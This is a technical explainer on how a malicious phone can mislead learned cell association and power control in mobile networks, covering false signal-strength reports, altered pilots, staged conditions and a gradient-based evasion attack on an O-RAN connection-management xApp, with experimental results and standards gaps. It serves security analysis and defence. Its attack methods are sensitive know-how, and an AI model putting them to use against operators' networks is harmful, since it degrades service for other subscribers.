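# How a malicious user device can mislead learned cell association and power control in wireless networks

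## How a learned controller runs a mobile network

Every mobile network must continually decide which cell serves each user device (cell association) and how each base station divides its limited transmit power among the devices it serves (power allocation). A user device, called user equipment (UE) in standards documents, is any phone, modem or sensor on the network. Operators have mostly used fixed rules for both decisions, but researchers and equipment makers now also train neural networks to make them. These neural networks take radio measurements supplied by the devices as input, so a hostile device can change the service that it and its neighbours receive by reporting false measurements or behaving in ways that produce misleading ones.

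### Cells, signal strength and power

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects devices to the operator's core network over the air. Its basic unit is the base station. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the classic design, a base station consists of a radio unit, which drives the antennas, and a baseband unit, which processes the signals. A cell is the area that a base station or one of its antenna sectors covers. Neighbouring cells overlap so that a moving device can switch from one serving cell to another without losing its connection. This switch is called a handover.

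Radio signals weaken with distance. A device far from its own base station and between several others is at the cell edge. *Cell Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, 2021), an account for lay readers, describes data rates there as typically low and unreliable. Signal strength is usually measured as reference signal received power (RSRP). Each cell broadcasts a known reference signal, and the device measures how strongly it arrives.

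Noise and interference both make reception worse. Noise is the random background that every receiver picks up, and interference is the signal of other base stations transmitting on the same frequencies. A base station that raises its power therefore helps its own devices but may harm those served by neighboring stations. It also has a power budget, a limit on its total output, so more power for one device can mean less for another.

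Claude Shannon's formula of 1948 connects signal quality to speed:

rate = log2(1 + signal/noise)

The result is the highest achievable rate in bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. A ratio of 3 gives log2(4) = 2, and a ratio of 15 gives log2(16) = 4, so five times the signal only doubles the rate. When other stations interfere, engineers add the interference to the noise in the denominator and call the ratio the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio (SINR) instead of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

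The formula describes a device that has the cell to itself. In practice the devices in a cell share its capacity, and the way they share it matters a good deal. Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, work with a "rate-fair" scheme, in which every device in a cell gets the same rate. If d1, d2 and so on are the rates the devices could reach alone, each receives

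1 / (1/d1 + 1/d2 + ...)

If a cell gives every device the same data rate, two devices that could reach rates of 4 and 2 alone each get 1/(1/4 + 1/2), or about 1.33, and the cell spends two thirds of its time on the weaker one. Adding a third device that could reach only 0.5 lowers all three to about 0.36. If the cell instead gave each device equal time, the third device would only reduce the others' share of time from a half to a third. One badly placed device can therefore slow down every device in its cell, by an amount that depends on the sharing scheme, which Schneider notes equipment vendors often do not disclose.

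Sharing also explains why joining the strongest cell can be a poor choice. Suppose four devices are in cell A, each with a ratio of 15, and split its time equally. Each gets a rate of 4/4 = 1. Cell B, on a different frequency, is empty, and one of the four devices receives it with a ratio of only 3. Under the strongest-cell rule, that device stays in cell A. If it moved to B, it would get a rate of 2, the other three would rise to 1.33 each, and the total rate would go from 4 to 6.

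The best cell for a device depends on the stations' power, which affects both the signal and the interference in the ratio. The signal is the serving station's power multiplied by the gain of the radio path, and the interference is the same product summed over all the other stations on the frequency. For example, a device at the edge of two cells that share a frequency might receive A at strength 4 and B at strength 3, with noise of 1. If A serves it, its ratio is 4/(3 + 1) = 1 and its rate is 1. If B serves it, the ratio is 3/(4 + 1) = 0.6 and the rate is about 0.68. If A then halves its power, service from A falls to a ratio of 0.5 and a rate of 0.58, while service from B rises to a ratio of 3/(2 + 1) = 1 and a rate of 1. B is now the better cell, although the device has not moved. Association also determines how many devices share each station's budget. A controller that chooses either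 association or power while holding the other constant can therefore easily do worse than one that chooses both together.

### The control loop

*DeepCoMP* (Schneider, Karl and colleagues, 2021) describes how a controller of this type would fit into a working network. Adding the power decision gives the following loop.

1. Every device measures the signals of the cells in range.
2. The device sends the results to its base station in a measurement report. For finer decisions it also returns channel state information (CSI), a description of how the radio path alters a signal, often boiled down to a single channel quality indicator.
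3. The base station combines the reports with what it can observe itself, such as which devices it is serving and how heavily loaded it is, and passes the result to the controller.
4. The controller chooses an action: connect this device to that cell, drop another connection, give one device more power and another less.
5. The base stations carry out the action. Data rates change, devices move, and the next round of measurements begins.

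Steps 1 and 2 happen inside equipment that the operator does not control. The transmit power is known at the base station, but only the device can directly measure how strong the signal is when it arrives. The DeepCoMP paper briefly addresses part of this problem by noting that the network can estimate each user's quality of service itself, so it need not rely on devices to report it truthfully. However, one of the inputs the paper suggests for this estimate is the channel quality indicator, which also comes from the device.

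### From a fixed rule to a learned policy

The simplest controller for step 4 connects each device to the cell it receives most strongly. Networks usually add a margin and a waiting time so that a device halfway between two cells does not keep switching between them. Engineers can read such a rule, predict what it will do and tune it by hand. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) write that, to the best of their knowledge, most infrastructure still relies on heuristics of this sort for the related task of connecting a device to several cells at once. They suspect this is because such heuristics are reliable and transparent.

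A learned controller replaces the written rule with a neural network. In most of this literature, the neural network is trained by reinforcement learning.

The *state* is the situation the controller faces: which devices are connected to which cells, how strong each link is, and how well each device is doing. No controller sees all of it. DeepCoMP calls the part that reaches the controller the *observation*, which leaves out details such as the devices' positions and the cells' internal scheduling. An *action* is a choice the controller can make, such as a new connection or a new split of power. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome after each action, typically an average of user satisfaction. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state or observation into an action, and here the neural network implements it.

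Training aims for the policy with the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards. With DeepCoMP's default factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Including later rewards is useful because connecting a device to a distant cell now can be worthwhile if it relieves a crowded one later. DeepCoMP's training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), starts from a policy that acts at random and improves it without hand-written rules about signal strength or load. A second neural network learns to estimate how much reward normally follows a given observation, and the algorithm makes actions that lead to more reward than estimated more likely.

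Developers train controllers in simulators because trial and error on a live network would mean sometimes deliberately giving customers bad service. Helson and colleagues at Ericsson Research study an alternative, offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded network data without new experiments. Most learned controllers go through the same loop, whatever their internal design. This includes a connection manager built on a graph neural network, a type of model that computes over the links between stations and devices.

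### mobile-env, an open simulator

A convenient example is mobile-env, a free Python simulator that Schneider, Werner and colleagues presented in *mobile-env* (2022). It grew out of the code for DeepCoMP, and Ericsson researchers were still building on it in 2025 and 2026. Its documentation lists five components that users can replace: a channel model, which computes the data rate of each link; an arrival model, which determines when devices come and go; a movement model; a scheduler, which shares each station's resources among its devices; and a utility function, which converts a device's data rate into a score for the user's experience.

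At each time step, the policy receives an observation and returns an action. The simulator applies the action, moves the devices, recomputes the rates and returns a new observation and a reward. It calculates signal loss over distance using the Okumura-Hata model, a standard formula for how radio waves fade in built-up areas. Devices move between random points. This setup is modelled on the basic DeepCoMP scenario, which has three cells 100 metres apart and three devices moving at 1 to 3 metres per second.

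Devices in mobile-env can connect to several cells at once, which is called coordinated multipoint. At each step, the policy can toggle one connection for each device, joining or leaving a cell, or do nothing. With N cells, each device therefore has N + 1 options. These options multiply across devices, so 5 devices and 3 cells allow 4^5 = 1,024 joint actions, while 20 devices and 7 cells allow 8^20, or roughly a billion billion.

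Because of that growth, it matters whether one agent (the reinforcement-learning term for whatever runs the policy) controls all devices or each device has its own. mobile-env supports both. DeepCoMP is the central version, and the same team built two distributed ones. DD-CoMP trains one neural network on every device's experience and gives each device's agent a copy, while D3-CoMP trains a different network for each device.

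| | One central agent | One agent per device |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | For every device: its connections, its signal quality from each cell, its utility | The same items for its own device, plus the load and average utility of each cell |
| Inputs with three cells | 7 per device | 13 in total |
| May do | Toggle one connection for each device, or leave it alone | Toggle one connection for its own device, or leave it alone |
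| Reward | Average utility of all devices | Average utility at the cells in range, weighted by the number of devices on each |

The developers chose the reward in the right-hand column based on an experiment. When they rewarded each agent only for its own device's utility, training converged sooner, but the agents learned greedy policies that took capacity for marginal gains. Training with the shared reward led to a 20% higher average quality of experience.

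In both arrangements, one device's reports can affect other devices. A central policy takes all reports as a single input and makes decisions for every device. With separate agents the effect is less direct. Each cell averages over the devices connected to it, and the agents of other devices use that average to judge whether the cell is worth joining. The input format can spread an error further. DeepCoMP divides all of a device's signal readings by the largest of them, so the strongest cell always scores 1. One inflated reading therefore shrinks all the device's other readings. Helson and colleagues replaced this scaling with fixed upper and lower reference values, though their concern was that the scaling made users hard to compare.

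They also changed the actions. The policy sets a signal-quality threshold for each base station instead of handling devices one by one, and any device that exceeds the threshold connects. At each step, the policy can raise each threshold slightly, lower it slightly or leave it unchanged, so three stations give 27 combinations regardless of the number of devices. They think real networks steer association in much the same way. Whether a device connects still depends on its signal-quality reading.

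The default actions do not include setting transmit power. In the basic DeepCoMP scenario, every cell transmits at a constant 30 dBm, or one watt, and the DeepCoMP paper describes power control as a separate, complementary problem. Researchers can replace mobile-env's built-in models with their own power decisions, but most published work on learned power allocation uses other simulators. mobile-env is also deliberately light and leaves out much of what a real network does. More importantly for security, the simulator calculates the signal readings that the policy receives, so training in the standard setup never exposes the policy to a device that reports false readings.

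Honest readings can also differ from actual conditions. Helson and colleagues added fading, the rapid fluctuation of a radio signal as its reflections combine and cancel. Fading changed the rates that devices obtained, but the policy still received steady values, because real systems average their measurements. A gap between the signal a device reports and the service it gets therefore doesn't prove that the device is dishonest.

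In the 2021 experiments, Schneider and colleagues compared their learned policies with a fixed heuristic that connects a device to every cell whose signal quality is at least a set fraction of the strongest cell's. At a fraction of 1, this is the strongest-cell rule. Across four ways of sharing capacity within the cells, the central policy scored on average twice as high as the heuristic and came within 0.4% of a brute-force search that tried every action at each step. The heuristic's best fraction was 1 under one sharing scheme, 0 under another and 0.5 under the other two. An operator would therefore have to know the scheme to choose the fraction well, but the learned policies did not require this information.

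However, the averages for the heuristic include its badly tuned settings, and where cells stood closest together, the fraction of 0.5 did about as well as the distributed policies. The score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the data rate, with limits at -10 and 10, so a policy that scores 2 where a rule scores 1 delivers about 26% more data, not twice as much. More recently, Nowosadko and colleagues measured 1.80 for a conventional neural-network policy in mobile-env and 1.43 for the best heuristic, over 15 runs with three devices and three stations. If their score follows the same formula, the policy's data rate was about 9% higher.

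Unlike written rules, the learned policies also depended on the movement patterns used in training. After training on a single pattern, the central policy and the one with separate networks did badly when devices moved differently, with average scores below zero. Training on randomly varied movement largely fixed this. A learned policy is dependable within the range of situations covered in training, but its behaviour outside that range is hard to predict.

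### O-RAN, the RIC and xApps

O-RAN, an open architecture for radio access networks that dates from 2018, gives a learned controller a place to run outside a simulator. It splits the base station into components that can come from different vendors and connects them through published interfaces. Control programs run on a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which comes in two versions. According to *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), programs on the near-real-time RIC, called xApps, act within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while programs on the non-real-time RIC, called rApps, take longer than a second and handle planning, policy guidance and model training. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run directly on the base station's components and react in under 10 milliseconds.

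The control loop carries over with little change. Devices and radio units produce the raw measurements. The distributed and centralised units, the two parts of the base station that process signals and manage connections, condense them into performance figures. The E2 interface delivers these figures to the near-real-time RIC, where an xApp computes a decision, and E2 carries the decision back. A device's report may reach the xApp as part of an aggregate. Third parties can supply xApps, much like apps in a phone's app store. The package page of mobile-env lists a 2022 resource-allocation xApp by Kouchaki and Marojevic among the projects that have used the simulator.

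Security researchers classify attacks on such controllers by the stage at which they occur and by how much the attacker knows. An evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained model so that it makes a bad decision. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in a policy, usually during training, and that has no effect until a chosen input pattern, the trigger, appears. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plan2Cleanse* that in reinforcement learning the trigger can stretch over tens or hundreds of time steps. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's general design but not its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's visible effects, which for an ordinary phone are the cell that serves it and its data rate.

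## What a user device can falsify and what the network verifies

A measurement passes through several steps between a cell's antenna and the controller, and the device can interfere with only some of them. According to Ericsson's *Detecting false base stations in mobile networks*, the network first configures which frequencies the device scans, how often it scans them and what it records, such as the identities and signal strengths of neighbouring cells.

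1. The cell broadcasts its reference signal. The device has no control over this signal, although another transmitter nearby can add to it.
2. The signal reaches the device's antenna. Whoever holds the device can change the strength by moving, turning or shielding it.
3. The modem calculates the RSRP. A modified modem can replace the result with any other number.
4. The device puts the number into a measurement report, encrypts the report and sends it. A modified device can also withhold it.
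5. The base station decrypts the report and checks that nobody altered it on the way.
6. The base station passes the number on, alone or combined with others, and the controller uses it as input.

Suppose a device receives its own cell at -95 dBm and a neighbouring cell at -105 dBm. The neighbour's signal is 10 decibels lower, which means it has a tenth of the power. If the device reports the neighbour at -90 dBm instead, the base station receives a correctly formatted report with an ordinary value. Nothing in steps 5 and 6 reveals that the value is 15 decibels too high.

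### False reports, altered pilots and staged conditions

A device can mislead the controller in three ways, and they leave different traces.

**False reports.** The device sends a number that it did not measure, as in the example above. It can falsify channel state information in the same way. The attacker needs a valid subscription and either control over the modem's software or a software-defined radio, which does the modem's work in ordinary programs. False reports also work against controllers that are not neural networks, such as a fixed rule or a conventional scheduler, because these also act on the numbers they receive.

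**Altered pilots.** Sometimes the base station measures the radio path itself. The device transmits a reference signal that both sides know in advance, called a pilot, and the base station compares what arrives with what it expected. If the path multiplies the signal by h and the pilot is x, the base station receives (noise aside)

y = h × x

and divides by x to find h. A device that transmits its pilot at half the agreed amplitude makes the base station calculate h/2. Power grows with the square of the amplitude, so the path appears to be four times weaker than it is. The device has not sent a false number, because the base station worked out the wrong number on its own.

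A device can also transmit at the same time as another device's pilot. If it copies that pilot, the base station obtains

estimate = h1 + a × h2

where h1 is the victim's path, h2 is the attacker's path and a is the relative amplitude of the copy. Engineers call this pilot contamination. A base station that sets its antenna weights from this estimate directs part of the victim's signal towards the attacker.

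An attacker may need little equipment. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) models a malicious user who disturbs another user's pilots with a single antenna. The receiver trains a neural network on the pilots, then uses it to decode the data that follow. The data part of each block is much longer than the pilot part, so a brief disturbance can spoil reception of a long transmission.

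**Staged conditions.** The device reports honestly, but its owner has arranged the conditions it reports. The owner can carry it to a spot with poor reception, move it back and forth between two cells, or use it to load a cell with traffic. In a rate-fair cell, a badly placed device slows the others equally, whether its position is accidental or deliberate.

One energy-saving use case in the mobile standards is to switch a cell off when its expected traffic falls below a threshold and move its remaining users elsewhere. An attacker could keep the cell running with a few devices that hold traffic just above the threshold. This takes more work than reporting a false number, because the attacker has to be there and generate real traffic, but checking the accuracy of reports cannot catch it because the reports are accurate.

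### Why a protected report can still be wrong

Mobile networks protect measurement reports with cryptography. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report, integrity protection reveals changes made in transit, and authentication ties the report to a subscriber. The device holds the secret keys it needs for all three, so a false measurement it sends can still pass the integrity and authentication checks.

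*Don't hand it Over* (Bitsikas and Pöpper, 2021) shows that an attacker can exploit handovers when a network relies on this protection alone. The study examined the cellular specifications and attacked the handover procedure using a false base station, with an honest phone as the victim. According to The Hacker News, the attacker first uses a smartphone to collect the details of legitimate cells nearby, then sets up a rogue station that impersonates one of them and broadcasts copies of its messages at higher power. The victim's phone measures the rogue station's strong signal and reports it under the identity of the genuine cell. The serving base station decrypts the report and starts a handover to what appears to be a better cell, and the phone attaches to the rogue station. The attacker can then cut off the phone's service or relay traffic between it and the network.

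The researchers identified six weaknesses, including unverified measurement reports, insecure broadcast messages and a lack of cross-checking while the network prepares the handover. All the phones they tested were susceptible: a OnePlus 6, an Apple iPhone 5, a Samsung S10 5G and a Huawei P40 Pro 5G. They wrote that the problem had affected every generation since 2G and remained unsolved. Two years later, *Precheck Sequence Based False Base Station Detection During Handover* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) still described a serving station that compares the signal powers the phone uploads and moves the phone to the strongest cell.

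In these experiments, the base station acted on wrong values that arrived in properly protected reports. A phone that invents the values would exploit the same weakness without a rogue station. The experiments did not involve a malicious phone or a learned controller.

The standards contain one idea for checking the values, though 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, treats reports mainly as a means of finding rogue cells. In Release 18, an annex to *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (TS 33.501) covers this use. The network can analyse reports from selected devices, areas or periods, using whatever method the operator's equipment implements. According to the annex's *Examples of using measurement reports*, unusual signal strength at a location can point to a station that transmits too powerfully, and a cell identity or frequency that does not match the operator's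 plan can expose an impostor. *Murat* (2021) presents a detector of this kind, which its developers tested in a laboratory and in an operator's network.

All of this relies on reports from phones. The annex addresses false reports in one sentence, which gives the example that reports from several devices can help filter out incorrect ones from a rogue device. It gives no procedure or threshold for doing so. The comparison also requires other devices close enough to receive similar signals, and even then a phone in a basement will report different signals from one on the street above, though both reports are accurate.

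### Other attackers and what they can reach

Papers on attacks against network AI assume quite different attackers, some of them with far more access than a phone has.

| Attacker | Can reach | Cannot reach by this means alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user device | Its own reports, pilots, position and traffic; other devices' pilots if it transmits over them | Other devices' protected messages, the controller's software, internal links |
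| Outside transmitter or jammer | Any signal in the air within its range | The contents of protected messages; it has no subscription and so sends no reports |
| Rogue cell | The signals that nearby phones measure; the traffic of phones that attach to it | The controller, except through what phones report |
| Hostile xApp | The data and control functions that the RIC grants it, often for many devices | Radio signals; data and functions that access control withholds |
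| Interceptor on an internal link | Measurements and commands of many devices, if the link is unprotected | Traffic on properly protected links |

One person can combine several of these roles, such as by carrying a phone and a separate transmitter. The attacker's knowledge also matters. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between what an attacker can access and what it knows. One form of access it lists is the ability to query the trained model on the machine that runs it. A hostile xApp might have nearly that much access. A phone can observe only its own service, and because it shares the network with many other devices, it cannot easily tell whether its own report caused a change.

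An outside transmitter can attack a report while the phone is sending it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, simulated this against a neural network that compresses channel state information on the phone and reconstructs it at the base station. A shaped disturbance with a thousandth of the feedback signal's power raised the reconstruction error about 8-fold in one version of the network and 25-fold in another, although the researchers had trained both to withstand random noise. However, the attacker knew the whole model, and the feedback was analog, meaning that the phone sent the compressed values without turning them into bits. Digital feedback with error correction is harder to disturb. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, cite a 2026 study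 by Zhu and colleagues that found attacks on this link ineffective under the conditions it considered. Zhai, Wang and colleagues therefore moved the attack to before the phone has calculated anything.

### An experiment with altered pilots

The system that Zhai and colleagues simulate uses separate frequencies for the two directions of traffic (frequency division duplexing, or FDD). It has a base station with 32 antennas and a phone with one. The base station cannot simply infer the path to the phone from the phone's own transmissions, so it sends pilots, which the phone uses to estimate the path. A neural network compresses the estimate into 104 values of 2 bits each, and the phone sends these 208 bits to the base station, where they arrive without error. A second neural network reconstructs the path from them, and the base station uses the result to aim its signal.

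The attacker is a separate transmitter, also with 32 antennas, that sends a disturbance during pilot transmission. It has access to both neural networks, the pilots and the phone's estimation method, but not to the current path between the base station and the phone. In the main experiment, it also has only the statistics of its own path to the phone, not the path's current state. The researchers trained a neural network to generate the disturbance that causes the largest error at the base station.

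The table gives the results when the attacker transmits with about 40% of the pilots' energy and has a strong direct path to the phone. The error is the squared difference between the estimated and true paths, divided by the squared size of the true path. The base station would get an error of 1 by assuming that the path was zero. The errors are converted here from decibels.

| Disturbance | Error in the phone's estimate | Error at the base station | Data rate (bit/s per hertz) |
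|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.08 | 3.29 |
| Random noise | 0.02 | 0.09 | 3.28 |
| Random noise aimed at the phone | 0.53 | 0.36 | 2.99 |
| Signal shaped to spoil the phone's estimate | 3.66 | 0.66 | 2.66 |
| Signal from the trained generator | 1.91 | 1.21 | 2.43 |

The generator's signal cut the data rate by 26%, while random noise with the same energy hardly changed it. Better aim explains only part of the difference, because noise aimed at the phone delivered almost the same energy as the generator's signal but caused less than a third of the error at the base station. The signal designed to ruin the phone's estimate (fourth row) damaged that estimate more than the generator's signal did, yet it caused less error at the base station because the neural networks removed much of that particular distortion. An attacker trying to mislead a learned system therefore benefits from knowing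 all of it, including the parts downstream of the point of attack.

The result depends heavily on the radio path. Without a direct path between the attacker and the phone, the error at the base station averaged 0.14 over a set of ten attacker paths, and the data rate was 3.22. When the attacker knew each of these paths exactly, the error rose to 1.34 and the data rate fell to 2.32. An attacker behind a building would therefore need exact knowledge of the path, which is hard to get in practice.

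Zhai and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, training the two feedback networks further while the generator kept adapting to them. In the main experiment, the error from an attack prepared for the original networks fell from 1.21 to 0.44. When the attacker prepared a new attack against the retrained networks, the error was 0.59. The data rate rose from 2.43 to 2.59, recovering less than a fifth of the loss caused by the attack.

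A malicious phone would not need to alter the pilots to falsify its own channel information, because it controls the 208 bits it sends. The experiment is more relevant to attacks on a neighbour. These are harder for an ordinary phone, which has few antennas and a transmitter that does not normally work on the frequencies the base station uses for pilots in an FDD network. A software-defined radio could transmit on those frequencies, but the attacker would then effectively be an outside transmitter. The simulation did not include a phone that alters the pilots it sends for the base station to measure. It also tested only the aiming of the signal, not a controller that assigns cells or divides power among users.

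### What the standards require of AI components

The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry group behind the open architecture, sets out protection for each internal link in the latest summary from its security work group, WG11 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). The E2 interface, which carries measurements to the near-real-time RIC, uses IPsec, a standard set of security protocols that provides confidentiality, integrity, proof of origin and protection against replayed messages. Several of the protections are optional on the link between the radio unit and the distributed unit.

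Proof of origin on E2 shows that a measurement came from a genuine part of the base station, but it does not cover the phone that supplied the measurement. These controls therefore protect well against the interceptor in the table above but do little to stop a phone from sending false measurements.

WG11 also has mandatory requirements for AI, several of which bear on false inputs:

- secure sourcing, sanitisation and transformation of data
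- prevention of data poisoning, which is the corruption of the data a model learns from
- adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to attacks while it learns
- robust models, and combinations of several models

Components must also handle unexpected inputs without losing their function. According to an earlier update from the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025), WG11 had added input validation for the data that the near-real-time RIC receives over E2. Such validation can reject a malformed message or an impossible value, but the false -90 dBm in the earlier example is a possible value in a well-formed message. Sanitisation and poisoning prevention could include comparing the reported value with other evidence about the radio conditions, but WG11's summary does not name such a check, and an operator reading the requirements might not think of one.

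The older US guidance, *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations* (NSA and CISA, 2022), comes from a joint working group of the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and industry. CISA's September 2022 announcement of it is now in an archive of material that may be out of date (CISA, 2022). The guidance uses "data poisoning" broadly, to include subtle changes to a model's inputs that look like random noise. It recommends that operators choose, train, deploy and update AI components in ways that harden them against such changes. For supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, it recommends offline training on known data before deployment. This keeps an attacker's reports out of the initial training, but a phone can still send false reports to the trained model.

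For xApps, the agencies advise mutual authentication, encrypted and tamper-proof communication, and independent evaluation of the software. An appendix lists published attacks in which radio signals fool an AI system that steers traffic, or an attacker supplies false readings of the radio spectrum. The agencies were evidently aware that false information can arrive over the air, but they do not recommend checking a phone's measurement against anything else.

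3GPP came closest to identifying the problem in an unapproved draft of its *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), which covers the use of AI in the radio network for energy saving, load balancing and mobility. The draft says that user devices supply input to the models, that adversaries may control some of this input, and that the consequences could include outages and poor performance. It also says that an attacker might not know which algorithm the network uses and might have no way to estimate how well an attack is working. The entry under potential security requirements is "N/A". The reason given is that the effect of poisoned data depends on the algorithm, which 3GPP does not standardise, so countermeasures are "left to the implementation".

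## Misleading cell association through signal-strength measurements

The damage from a false signal reading depends on how the controller uses it. A two-cell network is small enough to work out by hand and shows most of the important effects in the larger simulations.

### One false reading, two cells

Suppose a new device receives cell A with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and cell B with a ratio of 7. If it were the only device in the cell, it could reach log2(1 + 15) = 4 bits per second per hertz in A and log2(1 + 7) = 3 in B. But A already serves three devices and B serves one, and each cell divides its time equally among its devices. The new device would therefore get 4/4 = 1 bit per second per hertz in A and 3/2 = 1.5 in B. The controller assigns it to the cell where its rate would be higher, which is B.

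Now the device reports a ratio of 1 for cell B, which is 8.45 dB too low. The controller calculates log2(2)/2 = 0.5 for B and picks A instead. The table gives the resulting rates, assuming each of A's three devices could reach 4 alone and B's device could reach 3.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer | 1.5 (in B) | 1 (in A) |
| Each of A's three devices | 1.33 | 1 |
| B's device | 1.5 | 3 |
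| Total | 7 | 7 |

Each of A's devices loses a quarter of its data rate, and the malicious device loses a third of its own. B's device benefits, and the total data rate does not change. Because the malicious device also slows itself down, the attack makes sense only for someone who wants to harm others.

A device can gain by lying only if the controller's goal differs from its own. Suppose the controller maximizes the lowest rate in the network. The newcomer again could reach 4 in A and 3 in B, but A now serves two weak devices that could reach 2 each, and B serves three that could reach 4 each. If the newcomer joins A, the weak devices drop to 2/3 = 0.67 each. If it joins B, the lowest rate is its own, 3/4 = 0.75, so the controller picks B. If the device reports B's signal as 1.8 dB weaker than it is, its expected rate there appears to be 0.62, below 0.67, and the controller assigns it to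 A instead. Its real rate rises from 0.75 to 1.33, while A's two weak devices fall from 1 to 0.67 each.

In the first example, the strongest-cell rule would have assigned the newcomer to cell A even if every report were honest, because A has the stronger signal. The false report therefore cancels the benefit of a controller that takes load into account, but the network performs no worse than it would have under the strongest-cell rule.

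The device could also shield its antenna on the side facing B and then accurately report a weak signal from B. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls this the strongest form of the attack, since the device forges nothing and every cryptographic check passes. A's devices lose the same amount as before, but the controller chooses correctly, because A really is the better cell for a device that can barely receive B.

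### The connection manager

The most detailed published attack on learned cell association targets an xApp from Intel Labs, which is described in *Connection Management xAPP for O-RAN RIC* (Orhan, Narasimha Swamy and colleagues, 2021). The xApp represents the network as a graph, with cells and devices as nodes and radio links as the connections between them. A graph neural network gives the whole graph a single score, Q. To place a device, the xApp adds each possible connection to the graph in turn, computes the score and keeps the connection that scores highest.

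The inputs all derive from signal strength. Each device reports the RSRP of its serving cell and of the three closest cells, and the xApp converts each value into a capacity:

c = log2(1 + RSRP/noise)

The formula leaves out interference because the simulated network transmits at 30 GHz in narrow beams, where the designers consider interference from other cells negligible. A device's data rate is its capacity divided by the number of devices in its cell, as in the two-cell example.

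Each device node starts with two numbers, the sum of its capacities across the cells and its current rate. Each cell node starts with four, which include the total rate of the neighbouring cells and the total capacity that devices could reach with this cell. The network then runs two rounds of calculation in which every node combines its numbers with those of the nodes it is linked to, so information travels up to two links. A final layer adds up the results over all cells and turns them into the score.

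A false reading therefore changes both what the xApp expects for the device that sent it and the capacity totals of the cells. A single device has little effect on the totals. If 50 devices each report on four of six cells, a cell's total covers about 33 reports. If the typical capacity is 3, changing one report from 3 to 1 lowers the total by about 2%.

Orhan and colleagues trained the network by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network learns to predict the return of each action. Training starts from a partly connected network and connects the remaining devices one by one. After each connection, the algorithm compares the score with a target:

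target = reward + highest score available at the next step

It then adjusts the weights to bring the score closer to the target. One time in ten, it picks a connection at random instead of the best-scoring one, so that it also learns about choices it would otherwise avoid.

The basic reward is the change in total throughput that a new connection causes. For operators who care more about badly served users, the designers added a second term, the lowest device capacity in each cell, averaged over the cells. They trained the model on 1,000 simulated layouts, each with 6 cells and 50 devices in a hexagon 500 metres across, and then froze the weights.

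The xApp considers only cell-edge devices for reassignment, meaning those whose two strongest cell readings lie within a set margin, for example 3 dB. Other devices stay on their current cells but still count in the score. A handover request starts a new round of decisions for the cells named in the request and those near them, and the xApp then reassigns the cell-edge devices in that area as well.

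The xApp improved total throughput by up to 10% and the coverage rate (the data rate of the user at the 5th percentile) by 45 to 140% compared with the strongest-cell rule, depending on the layout.

### How the attack works

*Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024), also from Intel Labs, presents an evasion attack, which targets this type of controller after training. The researchers first had to define a successful attack. An attacker can aim to make an image classifier give any label other than the correct one, but a connection manager has no list of correct answers. A wrong decision, such as moving a device to its second-best cell, may also do little harm.

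The attacker's goal is to push as many devices as possible into the same cell, which is certain to harm the network. The attacker picks a target cell and looks for changes to the measurements that make the xApp assign every device that can receive the cell's signal to that cell. The same method works for other goals, such as connecting devices to their worst cells.

To find these changes efficiently, the attacker needs a gradient, which describes how a small change in each measurement affects the outcome. Most steps from measurement to decision have a usable gradient, because smooth formulas convert RSRP to capacity, capacity to the inputs, and the inputs to a score. The last step does not, because the xApp picks the cell with the highest score. If cell A scores 2.0 and cell B scores 1.9, the xApp picks A, and it still picks A if B rises to 1.95. The gradient is zero, so the attacker cannot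 use it to judge whether the change helped.

The researchers replaced this step with the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities:

p(cell) = exp(score of the cell) / sum of exp(score) over all cells

The attacker uses a softmax to convert the cells' scores into probabilities. With scores of 2.0 for cell A and 1.9 for cell B, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475. If B's score rises to 1.95, its probability rises to 0.488, so the attacker can see that the change goes in the right direction. The attack maximises the sum of log p(target cell) over all devices. The xApp doesn't use the softmax and still picks the cell with the highest score.

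The attacks on radio measurements change each RSRP value by at most a set number of decibels in either direction, to keep the changes small enough to be plausible. A limit of 9 dB allows an eightfold change in power, and a limit of 20 dB allows a hundredfold change. Because the attacker can raise one cell's value and lower another's, a 9 dB limit allows the difference between their values to change by up to 18 dB.

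### What the attacks cost

The experiments used five layouts with 6 cells and 50 devices. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than the strongest-cell rule's. The last column of the table combines this lead with each reported loss, on a scale where the coverage rate without an attack is 100 for the strongest-cell rule and 154 for the xApp.

| What the attacker alters | Limit on each value | Loss of coverage | Coverage left (simple rule = 100) |
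|---|---|---|---|
| The neural network's inputs | A cap on each input number | about 48% | 80 |
| All devices' RSRP, model known | 9 dB | about 13% | 134 |
| All devices' RSRP, substitute model | 9 dB | about 10% | 139 |
| RSRP of 10 devices | 20 dB | 15% | 131 |
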